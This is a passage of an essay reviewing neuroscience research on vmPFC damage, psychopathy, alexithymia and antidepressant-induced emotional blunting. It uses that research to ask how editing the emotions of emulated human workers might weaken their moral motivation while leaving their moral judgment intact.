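
| Measure | Comparison group | Reward for oneself | Reward for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | Healthy people | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Credits earned | Patients with other damage | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Odds of choosing to work | Healthy people | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Odds of choosing to work | Patients with other damage | 1.01 | 0.23 |
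| Loss of a reward's value through effort | Patients with other damage | 1.02 | 2.18 |

The patients earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group did, and about the same for themselves. If a healthy person accepted 80% of the offers to work for a stranger, someone with odds a third as high would accept about 57%.

The last row comes from a mathematical model of the choices. In the version that fitted best, effort reduced a reward's value by the square of the effort multiplied by a number that measured how much the person minded working. The researchers estimated this number separately for the participant's own rewards and for the stranger's. For the stranger's, it was more than twice as high in the vmPFC patients as in patients with other damage. Everyone in the study, healthy or injured, minded effort more when a stranger would benefit, and vmPFC damage made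 this bias stronger.

Some patients also chose to help but then did not squeeze hard enough to earn the reward. After choosing to work, the patients reached the required force 95% of the time for themselves but 87% of the time for the stranger, while healthy people managed about 97% for both. Since the patients could squeeze hard enough for themselves, Lockwood and colleagues attribute the failures to weak motivation and call the behaviour "superficial prosociality". The difference in force was clear only in comparison with healthy people, so it is less secure than the difference in earnings. If the difference in force is real, counting how often an edited worker agrees to help would overstate how much it helps.

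A patient might also help less because he does not understand what other people want. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this inability from a lack of motivation to empathise. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, patients recognised other people's intentions about as accurately as the comparison groups, though earlier studies had mixed results. Misunderstanding is even less likely to explain Lockwood's results, because the screen showed exactly what the stranger would receive.

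The effect depended heavily on where the injury was. Patients with damage near the midline of the brain were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Those with damage slightly further to the side were more willing to help than other vmPFC patients. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* also found that concern for others can fail separately from concern for oneself. Patients with a thinner right vmPFC and neighbouring cortex were less averse to harming other people, but no less averse to harming themselves. Dementia damages many brain areas, so this link does not prove that the thinning caused the change. Lockwood's result is more troubling for anyone planning an emotion edit, because two edits in nearly the same part of the brain could push a worker's concern for others in opposite directions.

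### Injury in childhood

All six patients in the 2007 study had grown up with healthy brains, but neurologists at the University of Iowa also described two people whose frontal lobes were damaged before the age of two. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, which damaged both her frontal lobes, including the vmPFC. The other had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who turned out well. As young adults they lied constantly, stole, threatened or attacked people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse.

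The two patients resembled EVR in some ways. They could not keep a job or manage money, and they kept choosing the losing decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. But unlike EVR, they could not solve moral problems in words, and they reasoned about dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 patients injured in adulthood, who generally did not steal or attack people. Any harm they did was usually to themselves. Koenigs and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Saver and Damasio of one such patient, who still knew social conventions and could use that knowledge.

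Two cases can't show what early damage generally does, and the second patient's injury extended well beyond the vmPFC. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) therefore compared a group of people injured in childhood or adolescence with people injured as adults. They used 50 scenarios and divided the easier moral ones into two kinds. In the first, the respondent could gain by breaking a moral rule, such as by lying on a résumé or harming an annoying boss. In the second, the respondent could protect people by committing a less personal wrong, such as lying to save others from injury.

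People with early vmPFC damage approved of the selfish acts more often than any other group. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014), an account of the research, reports that approval was highest among those injured before age 5 and lower among those injured between 8 and 17. People injured between 30 and 60 rejected the selfish acts about as often as healthy people. The early group answered normally when a lie would protect others, so they seem to give other people's welfare some weight, but apparently too little when it conflicts with their own interests.

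The researchers explain the difference by how children learn. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and hears a parent object. With a working vmPFC, the child comes to feel that grabbing is bad, and over the years this feeling becomes part of a rule. An adult who loses the vmPFC still has the rule, but a child who loses it may never form one, even with careful parents. If this is right, people need certain feelings to acquire morality but can keep much of its content without them. The patients' ages at injury support this explanation, but someone injured at three has also lived with the injury much longer than someone injured at 50, and the damage could have affected their schooling and friendships in ways that made them more selfish.

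### The comparison with an edited adult

An emulation of an adult would have learned its morality in a human childhood, before anybody edited it, so it would resemble the patients injured as adults. If an edit weakened its concern for others, we should expect it to keep condemning lies on résumés and attacks on annoying bosses, and it would probably pass an ethics exam of such questions. It would more likely show the losses that Lockwood and colleagues measured, turning down more chances to help when helping took effort and putting less effort into the help it agreed to give. The firm might not notice, because the emulation would work as hard as ever for its own rewards.

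This comparison applies best to an edit that damages guilt, compassion or the valuation system, whether or not the programmers intended the damage, and much less to one that removes only boredom or fear. The injuries impair more than emotion. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who had trouble thinking of workable solutions to everyday social problems, such as how to calm an angry friend at a party, and who were poor at imagining future or fictitious events. Either difficulty could affect their answers to a dilemma. It is also unclear how much feeling the patients lose. In one study, they reported normal emotions when researchers put them in different moods, and they generally reported more unpleasant feeling than other people did. The vmPFC has no agreed borders, and no two patients have exactly the same injury.

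Lockwood's study avoids two of the main weaknesses of the earlier work, since it had 25 patients and used real effort and real money. But squeezing a handle to earn a stranger a bonus is a small kindness compared with reporting a fraud and losing one's job for it. Nobody has tested these patients on a choice like the second one under controlled conditions.

The research on children may matter for edited adults too. An emulated worker would face moral questions that its human original never met, such as what it owes to another copy of itself that an employer is about to delete, and it could not settle them by remembering a rule from childhood. If people need the feelings supported by the vmPFC to learn new moral rules at any age, an edited worker could keep its old morality but fail to learn the rules its new circumstances require. The studies of early injury do not test this, because all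 those patients were injured while still learning the basic rules.

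## Psychopathy and moral knowledge without concern

The two Iowa patients injured in infancy grew up to lie, steal and show no remorse. Some people with no known injury grow up much the same way. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. A common view is that psychopathic people know right from wrong but do not care. If that view is right, psychopathy is the nearest human example of an emotion edit that removes moral motivation but leaves moral judgment intact. The evidence that psychopathic people know right from wrong is fairly good, but how much they care is harder to establish, partly because of how clinicians measure psychopathy.

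### Hare's checklist

Studies of offenders usually rely on the Psychopathy Checklist, designed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A clinician interviews the offender, reads his records and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30, according to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of research on the checklist. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* divides the items into two groups. One group covers interpersonal and emotional traits, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, and the other covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life, such as early behaviour problems and living off other people.

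Only four of the items deal directly with missing emotion: lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. A man who scored zero on all four could still reach 32 on the other sixteen. He would be unusual, because the traits tend to occur together, but two offenders with the same total can differ a great deal in what they feel. If a high-scoring group does badly on a test, the cause could be missing emotion, impulsiveness, drug use or years in prison.

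*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, by Campos, Pasion and colleagues, found different patterns of empathy in antisocial groups and in people with high psychopathy scores. It combined 477 records covering about 143,000 people. Antisocial groups were 0.43 standard deviations below other people in cognitive empathy, which is working out what somebody thinks or feels, but only 0.11 below in affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. People with high psychopathy scores were 0.22 below in cognitive empathy and 0.40 below in affective empathy. A gap of 0.40 means that about two thirds of the comparison group score above the average psychopathic person, so the two groups overlap heavily. Because the patterns differ, a study that mixes criminal conduct with callousness is likely to mix two different weaknesses in empathy.

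### How another person's distress makes harm unpleasant

Many social animals stop attacking when an opponent signals submission. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a similar mechanism, which normally halts aggression when they see somebody in distress. He later developed this idea into a theory of how children learn morality. *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* describes the theory in terms of conditioning.

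Like the researchers who studied early vmPFC damage, Blair thinks that children learn from the tears of people they hurt, but he gives the amygdala a central role. Most children find a sad or frightened face unpleasant in itself, like a loud noise. When a boy hits his sister and she cries, his amygdala links the act with this unpleasantness, and after enough such episodes the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair (2007) adds that when the boy is deciding whether to hit, the amygdala signals the expected distress to the vmPFC, which represents the act as having a bad outcome and so helps steer him away from it.

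Smacking the boy would be a poor substitute. The pain comes only when a parent is present and willing to use force, so he is likely to learn to fear the parent instead of the act. His sister's distress occurs every time he hurts her. A child who doesn't find other people's distress unpleasant will therefore not learn the lesson, even with good parents. Blair cites a study in which parenting that encouraged empathy reduced antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional traits of psychopathy.

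The theory also fits the kind of violence psychopathic people commit. Many conditions, including frontal lobe injury in adults, make people more likely to lash out when someone threatens or frustrates them. Psychopathy does this too, but it also raises the risk of what Blair calls instrumental aggression, violence used to get something, as in a mugging. A victim's terror would give most people who want money a strong reason to stop, but on Blair's account, a psychopathic mugger lacks that reason and wants the money just as much.

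### Tests of moral knowledge

Blair's theory predicts a gap in moral knowledge as well as in concern. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair thinks children make this distinction because they link only hair-pulling to a victim's distress. Someone who never formed that link would regard violence as merely against the rules.

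In 1995 Blair tested this on patients in psychiatric hospitals, whom *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes as legally classified under "Psychopathic Disorder". They did fail to separate the two kinds of rule, but in the opposite way to what the theory suggests. They tended to call every transgression unacceptable, even a breach of convention that an authority had allowed. The sample was small, and patients who hoped for release had a reason to sound strict.

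In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to stop people from looking good by condemning everything. They made 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy choose which acts were moral wrongs and which were merely conventional ones. IQ predicted how well a prisoner did, but the total psychopathy checklist score did not. Levy points out that prisoners with more of the emotional traits, the part of the checklist that Blair's theory is about, did do worse. He also objects that a prisoner could pass the forced-choice test by knowing how other people classify the acts, whether or not he sees anything different about hurting someone. The result is good evidence that psychopathic prisoners know how others classify the acts, but weak evidence about any deeper moral understanding.

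In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima and two colleagues (2010) tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men on 21 sacrificial dilemmas that earlier researchers had given to vmPFC patients. All three groups approved of impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their rates of approval did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the psychopathic offenders' levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly, while the other men's did. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make normal judgments about these dilemmas without normal emotional reactions.

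Fourteen offenders are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The psychopathic group said yes more often on eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would help other people, and the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points on four of those eight. The "don't care" half of the title also goes beyond the experiment, in which no choice required participants to give anything up. Cima and colleagues inferred from the men's crimes and diagnoses that they didn't care.

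Other studies found differences in some subgroups or on some questions. Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2011), in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, divided psychopathic prisoners by anxiety level. Only those with low anxiety approved of more personal harms than other prisoners did. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do the harmful act but no more likely to call it acceptable. The common view predicts this separation between judgment and motivation, although the students were only imagining what they would do.

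Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, which ask people to explain or rank reasons. The result for reasoning tests could have been due to chance. Even these figures may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published samples but only 0.03 in unpublished ones.

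The differences are somewhat clearer when researchers ask what people value. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, questioned 222 male offenders and found that those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Across several such studies, Marshall and colleagues calculated a still modest correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. This fits the idea that psychopathic people can usually say which acts are wrong but give less weight to the harm that makes them wrong. Similarly, people who suffer vmPFC damage as adults still condemn ordinary wrongs but make less effort for a stranger.

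These tests may have a gap, because most of the dilemmas involve death or injury, while Blair's theory is about distress. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, therefore examined fear and physical harm separately in samples from the general public. They found that psychopathic traits did affect judgments about frightening somebody. General rules against killing are easy to learn from words, but it may be harder to learn from words alone why a threat that causes no physical injury is wrong.

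### Learning from punishment

Psychopathic people also have trouble learning to avoid choices that bring penalties. In a passive avoidance task, a player learns to respond to items that bring a reward and to leave alone items that bring a penalty. Blair reports that psychopathic people are markedly bad at leaving the penalised items alone, and that they also do poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task. These are failures of sound judgment more than of morality, since the player is the one who loses. Psychopathic people's appetite for reward seems more normal. K. S. Blair and colleagues (2006), who compared rival theories of psychopathy, quote the psychologist Don Fowles's claim that psychopathic people "show no deficit in reward learning".

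The traditional explanation is that psychopathic people feel too little fear. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken repeatedly sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock. Most people came to sweat at the sound, but psychopathic people sweated less. In later experiments, offenders watched a countdown to a shock, and the psychopathic ones reacted less and much later in the countdown. Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, lists similar deficits in people with amygdala damage, including weaker startle responses and difficulty recognising fearful faces.

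Recent evidence is less consistent. Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, linked weak conditioning in 14 violent offenders to their interpersonal and emotional traits. But Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, reported more amygdala activity than normal, and argued that many earlier studies had selected participants too loosely. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared the responses of 21 psychopathic and 43 other offenders to fearful and neutral faces, and found moderate evidence against any difference specific to fear.

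In *Parsing fear* (2016), Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reassessed the older research, distinguishing detecting and reacting to a threat from consciously feeling afraid. They found reasonably good evidence that psychopathic people have a deficit in detecting and reacting to threats, but much weaker evidence that they feel less fear. Some researchers also doubt that emotion explains the weak reactions. According to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, attention-based theories hold that psychopathic people react less to threats because they don't process them adequately. On this view, a man absorbed in opening a safe might ignore a siren but be as frightened as anyone once he noticed it.

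An edit that removes fear could therefore be quite unlike psychopathy, because an emulated worker might notice every danger and feel no fear, while a person with psychopathy can feel fear but often misses the warning.

### Empathy on instruction

If attention is part of the explanation, psychopathic people might respond more normally to others' pain when somebody directs their attention to it. Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested this by scanning offenders' brains. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that the participants watched clips of somebody's hand being hurt, then watched with instructions to imagine what the person was feeling, and experienced the same treatment on their own hands. This let the researchers check how far watching pain activated the same brain areas as feeling it.

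The overlap was weaker in the psychopathic offenders than in other people when they simply watched, but similar when they tried to imagine the person's feelings. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes the change more cautiously, as a smaller reduction in activity. It also describes another study in which offenders imagined that pictured injuries were happening to someone else, and those with high scores still showed an unusual pattern of brain activity. So instruction probably helps, but it may not make the response fully normal.

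Most earlier experiments only recorded how people responded while passively looking at pictures. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that such experiments can show that psychopathic people do not respond normally, but not that they cannot. This is a serious problem for the idea that they lack a component other people have. They may have a working capacity for empathy but seldom use it, because they pay little attention to other people's feelings or have little wish to share them.

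Brain activity is also weak evidence of moral motivation. An offender might imagine a victim's pain vividly because a researcher asked him to, then lose interest when the scan ended. An employer could face the same problem with an edited worker, which might respond normally when asked to consider a customer's feelings but never consider them unprompted. A useful test would give the worker a chance to notice somebody's distress while it was busy with something else.

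### Doubts about the empathy deficit

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues including Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths think researchers have exaggerated these deficits from the start. Larsen argues that little evidence shows that psychopathic people lack moral values or cannot make moral judgments, and the small correlations Marshall and colleagues found support him. In 2025 he and three colleagues reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people whom clinicians had scored on the checklist. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the review, only 182 of the 1,672 reported results (11%) were statistically significant.

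If psychopathy had no connection with empathy, about 5% of the results, or roughly 84, would be significant by chance. The actual number is about twice that, but the reviewers suspect that researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave significant results. Counting significant results can also miss a real difference, because a study with 20 people in each group has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 0.40 gap that Campos and colleagues found. Larger studies should find the gap more often, but in the 2025 review high-powered studies had a slightly higher share of null results than low-powered ones (89% against 81%), which is hard to reconcile with a large, general deficit.

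The two reviews covered different research, and Campos and colleagues drew on about seven times as many records. Questionnaires can also inflate a correlation, because someone who admits that other people's feelings don't move him may raise his psychopathy score and lower his empathy score with nearly the same answer. But I would be too generous to psychopathic people if I treated every null result as evidence of concern.

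In many of the tests, people had to name the emotion in a photographed face, but a person can recognise terror without being troubled by it.

The sceptics' case is strongest against the claim that psychopathic people cannot empathise, and against the brain theories built on that claim. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of the area that includes the vmPFC and found "predominantly null relationships" with psychopathy. Michael Koenigs, a co-author, had led the 2007 study of moral judgment after vmPFC damage. If psychopathic people usually have a normal vmPFC, their resemblance to those patients is behavioural, and Blair's account of what happens at the moment of choice needs better evidence.

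### Removing concern from an adult

*The anatomy of empathy* reports that children can show much the same emotional and behavioural traits as psychopathic adults. Blair cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for 67% of the variation in callous and unemotional traits at ages seven and nine. A psychopathic adult has therefore probably reacted weakly to other people's distress for as long as he has been taught morality. An emulated worker would have been taught morality while its emotions were still intact.

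On Blair's theory, an edit that stopped an adult worker from reacting to distress would at first leave intact the link between hitting people and feeling bad. But it would stop the worker from forming new links of this kind, for example between a new type of contract and the misery it caused customers. The old links might also fade, as conditioned fears often do when nothing renews them, but nobody has tested this for moral learning. If the edit also blocked the signal from the amygdala to the vmPFC, the old lessons would immediately stop influencing the worker's choices, though the worker could still recite them.

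Psychopathy also leaves in place most of the motives that lead people to harm others. Psychopathic people want money and status, get angry, and are prone to boredom, a trait on Hare's checklist. Blair notes that poverty is unrelated to the emotional part of psychopathy but makes antisocial conduct more likely because it supplies a motive. An emulated worker on a subsistence wage could have that motive too. If an edit removed its concern for others and left its desires alone, the worker might cheat or threaten people when doing so benefited it. If the edit also removed desire and anger, the worker might be harmless but would have little reason to protect anyone.

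Psychopathy is a poor model for removing boredom, because psychopathic people are more prone to boredom than most. It is only a partial model for removing fear, because psychopathic people react weakly both to threats and to other people's distress, and studies cannot easily separate the effects of the two. How well it models the removal of grief depends largely on the method used. Psychopathic people form weaker attachments, so they have less to grieve for. A programmer who prevented grief by weakening a worker's attachment to other people would be moving the worker towards psychopathy, but one who left the attachment intact and shortened the mourning might not be.

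## Alexithymia and emotional blunting from antidepressants

Researchers studying psychopathy cannot easily separate the effects of missing emotion from those of impulsiveness and imprisonment, but alexithymia and emotional blunting are milder and common among people living ordinary lives. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. People with emotional blunting, which many patients on antidepressants report, have weaker feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant. An accountant with alexithymia might lie awake before an audit without knowing whether she was frightened, angry or ill. If she had emotional blunting instead, she would know she was frightened but feel less fear than she used to.

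Blunting is closer than alexithymia to editing a mind's emotions, because it weakens feelings in an adult who once had them at full strength. Alexithymia is relevant because, if feelings help people judge and choose, a person may need to read a feeling correctly to use it.

### The Toronto questionnaire

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, so totals run from 20 to 100. Seven statements concern identifying feelings, such as "When I am upset, I don't know if I am sad, frightened, or angry". Five concern finding words for feelings, and the other eight concern a habit of focusing on outward events instead of one's inner life. A total of 61 or more counts as alexithymia, and 52 to 60 as possible alexithymia.

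The questionnaire's weakness is that it relies on people describing their inner lives accurately, which alexithymic people find hard. Someone who had never noticed the difficulty could get a low score. An employer who asked edited workers how they felt would have the same problem if the edit had also damaged their ability to tell.

### Alexithymia and sacrificial dilemmas

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, gave the questionnaire to 331 Italian-speaking volunteers online. The volunteers also rated, from 1 to 7, how morally appropriate it would be to harm one person to save five in two dilemmas. Pushing a large person off the footbridge received an average rating of 2.5, and flipping a switch to divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one received 4.6.

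Volunteers with more alexithymia found the push more appropriate. Each extra point on the questionnaire multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.025, or by about 1.6 over 20 points. If 20% of people with a score of 41 rated the push at 5 or above, we would expect about 29% of people with a score of 61 to do the same. The link with ratings of the switch was only slightly weaker, at 1.017 per point, and narrowly missed statistical significance. So the study gives little reason to think that alexithymia affects judgments about hands-on harm more than judgments about other harm.

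Patil and Silani propose that alexithymic people accept the push more readily because they feel less empathic concern, meaning warmth and compassion, for the man who would die. Volunteers with more alexithymia reported less empathic concern for other people, and those who reported less found the push more appropriate. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, had found the same link between low concern and accepting the sacrifice.

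The figures only partly support that. The path through empathic concern linked a rise of one standard deviation in alexithymia to a rise of only 0.015 standard deviations in the rating of the push, so most of the association must have another source. One possible source, which Patil and Silani take from work by Nancy Koven, is that people confused by strong feelings get into the habit of suppressing them. They measured everything at the same time, so "leads to" in their title is an inference. People with little concern for others might instead develop alexithymia because they have had less practice at thinking about feelings.

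The volunteers with high alexithymia had emotions too. They reported more personal distress, such as going to pieces in an emergency, and this was the clearest association in the study. Alexithymia is therefore a poor model of a worker who has had an emotion removed, and seems closer to the case of one who still has the emotion but can't use it well.

### Alexithymia in autistic people

Alexithymia affects fewer than one in ten people in the general population but about half of autistic people, so differences between autistic and non-autistic people in any study may be partly due to alexithymia. Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, separated the two by comparing 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults who had similar alexithymia scores, ages and IQs.

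The participants read 100 statements, such as "I could easily hurt you" and "I bought you a present", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to someone. They later reread the statements and chose the emotion each one would make them feel. Brewer and colleagues combined the acceptability ratings into a single score, which was higher for people who thought it more acceptable to upset others and less acceptable to please them.

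The autistic and non-autistic groups had similar average scores. Among the non-autistic adults, the score correlated strongly with alexithymia (r = 0.72) and was also higher in those who chose unusual emotions for the statements. Among the autistic adults, neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the non-autistic adults consulted their own emotional reactions, so those who misread their reactions gave odd answers. The autistic adults may have relied on learned social rules, which do not depend on reading one's feelings.

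The samples were so small that the size of these correlations is very uncertain. The non-autistic group also covered a much wider range of alexithymia scores than the autistic group, which would make a correlation easier to detect in that group. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits*, a study of autistic adults' answers to sacrificial dilemmas, gives another reason why alexithymia might seem to have no effect in autism. In this account, autistic traits increase personal distress, which pushes people towards refusing to harm one person to save others, while alexithymia lowers concern for the victim, which pushes them towards accepting it. The two influences could cancel out and leave answers that look normal.

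Philosophers have used autism to argue about whether moral belief needs feeling to motivate anyone, but Brewer's experiment concerns only judgment. If its result holds, two people can reach similar moral judgments by different routes, only one of which depends on reading one's own emotions. The same edit might then distort one emulated worker's judgment and leave another's intact, depending on whom the firm had copied, so a successful test on one emulation would be weak evidence about another.

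Neither Brewer's experiment nor Patil and Silani's asked anyone to give something up for another person, so neither measured moral motivation. The nearest evidence is a study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, which, according to Patil and Silani, found that people with more alexithymia felt less distress at others' suffering and were less motivated to relieve it. That is also a correlation, and Patil and Silani's own volunteers reported more distress if they had more alexithymia. A questionnaire about emergencies in general may not measure the same thing as a reaction to one suffering person, which could explain the difference.

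### How many patients report blunting

Shulman suggested that programmers might begin by simulating the effects of drugs on an emulation, and antidepressants are among the drugs whose emotional effects researchers have studied most closely. The common antidepressants are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to other cells and then take it back up. SSRIs block this reuptake, so the serotonin acts for longer.

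In 2009 Price, Cole and Goodwin interviewed people taking SSRIs and searched patient websites for similar accounts. Some patients had marked emotional symptoms that they blamed on the drug, and some reported caring less about themselves and other people. Most thought they could distinguish these effects from the symptoms of their illness. Interviews like these can show that an experience occurs, but not how common it is.

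Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017) therefore ran an internet survey, reported in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*. Of 669 depressed patients on treatment, 46% reported blunting (52% of the men and 44% of the women). Later surveys have found higher rates. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (2026) cites one in which about 60% of 1,829 users reported blunting and another in which 71% of 953 did, but warns that people with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. Blunting is common, but nobody knows the rate very precisely.

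The surveys also don't show how much of the blunting comes from the drugs. Depression itself can leave people numb, and in the survey by Goodwin and colleagues, patients with more severe depression reported more blunting. They concluded that blunting is a symptom of depression as well as a side effect of treatment. Two of the four authors worked for a research institute of the drug company Servier, which is a reason for some caution about a conclusion that partly blames the illness. Still, the two causes are hard to separate, because a patient who feels little after six months on an SSRI may be blunted by the drug or only partly recovered from depression.

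Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, asked 752 patients with blunting how they thought their antidepressant affected them. Forty per cent agreed that it seemed to make them "just not care about things that should matter", and 42% that it made them feel disconnected from the people around them. The figure for not caring was 40% both in patients who were still acutely ill and in those in remission, who should have reported it less often if lingering depression were the cause. This suggests that depression does not explain the indifference, but everyone in the survey already had blunting, so the patients in remission were not typical of people who had recovered.

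Dose provides another hint that the drugs contribute to blunting. Ma, Cai and Wang (2021), in *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder*, report that higher doses seem more likely to cause it and that most clinicians respond by lowering the dose or changing the drug. They also found no agreement on the cause. Giving the drug to people who aren't ill is the cleanest way to separate its effects from those of the illness.

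### A month of escitalopram in healthy people

Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, studied 66 healthy volunteers in Copenhagen. For at least 21 days (26 on average), 32 took 20 mg a day of the SSRI escitalopram and 34 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who was taking which. The volunteers then took a long series of tests of memory, attention, self-control, social judgment and learning.

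One learning test was a reversal learning game, like those that some vmPFC patients find hard, in which the feedback was sometimes misleading. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. But when Langley and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each choice, the escitalopram group had lower reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly learned value affects the next choice.

Learning and choosing are separate steps in such a model. Suppose a player currently values option A at 0.5 and then wins one point from it. With a learning rate of 0.2, the player closes a fifth of the gap between 0.5 and 1, so the value of A rises to 0.6. After many turns, the player might value A at 0.7 and option B at 0.3. The model then turns these values into a probability of choosing A:

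P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (0.7 − 0.3)))

Here s is reinforcement sensitivity. A player with s = 5 chooses A about 88% of the time, while a player who has learned the same values but has s = 2.5 chooses it about 73% of the time. If those values are the true chances of winning, the first player would win about 65 times in 100 turns and the second about 59. A player with s = 0 would choose at random.

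The learning rates in this game did not differ between the groups. In a second game, the volunteers on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just paid off, which also suggests lower sensitivity. Langley and colleagues think this lower sensitivity could cause blunting, since both rewards and penalties would influence behavior less. The idea is plausible, but players who care less about winning and players who choose more haphazardly would have similarly low values of s in the model.

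A later report on the same trial, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025), makes the mechanism less certain. In a brain scanner, 64 of the volunteers played a different game, choosing between pairs of pictures, some of which could win money and some of which could lose it. This time the escitalopram group did not have lower reinforcement sensitivity. They had a lower learning rate for penalties when trying to avoid losses, but this difference met only the looser of the researchers' two statistical standards. A brain area that helps to process the value of outcomes was also less active in the escitalopram group when they received feedback in the winning trials.

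Other experiments with healthy people have had mixed results. The 2025 report describes one in which a week of an SSRI strengthened learning from punishment and weakened learning from reward, and another in which two weeks improved learning from both. SSRIs seem to change how people respond to good and bad outcomes, in ways that depend on the task and the length of treatment.

The volunteers' moral judgments did not differ between the groups, and neither did their attention, memory or performance in an ultimatum game. A trial of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one. About half of the escitalopram group guessed that they were on the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group, so the concealment was imperfect. But it is hard to see how guessing correctly would produce this pattern of results.

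An employer who tried a simulated SSRI on a worker might see similar results. The worker's memory and attention would be intact, its error rate would look normal and it would give the usual answers to moral questions. The one clear change would show up only if somebody fitted a model to the worker's individual choices. Such a change does little damage over a month in a laboratory, but nobody knows what it would do over years of decisions about money or colleagues, where the effects of even slightly weaker attention to consequences could add up.

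### Citalopram and the aversion to harm

In a 2010 study, the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of the SSRI citalopram. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2010), the volunteers became more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only where the harm was emotionally vivid. The effect was stronger in people with more empathy. If SSRIs weakened every feeling, we might expect the opposite result, with people on them resembling patients with vmPFC damage, who more often approve of pushing the man off the footbridge.

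Citalopram also made people less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a rejection costs the other player money. Patients with vmPFC damage differ from healthy people in the opposite direction on both tests. Crockett proposes that serotonin makes people more averse to harming anyone, including a person who has treated them badly.

Whether this is a moral improvement is debatable. The philosopher John Harris favours many kinds of human enhancement but doubts that drugs can make people behave better. *Normal Human Variation* notes that he repeatedly refers to this experiment in his objections. A worker who could not bring themselves to hurt anybody might also fail to report a dishonest colleague.

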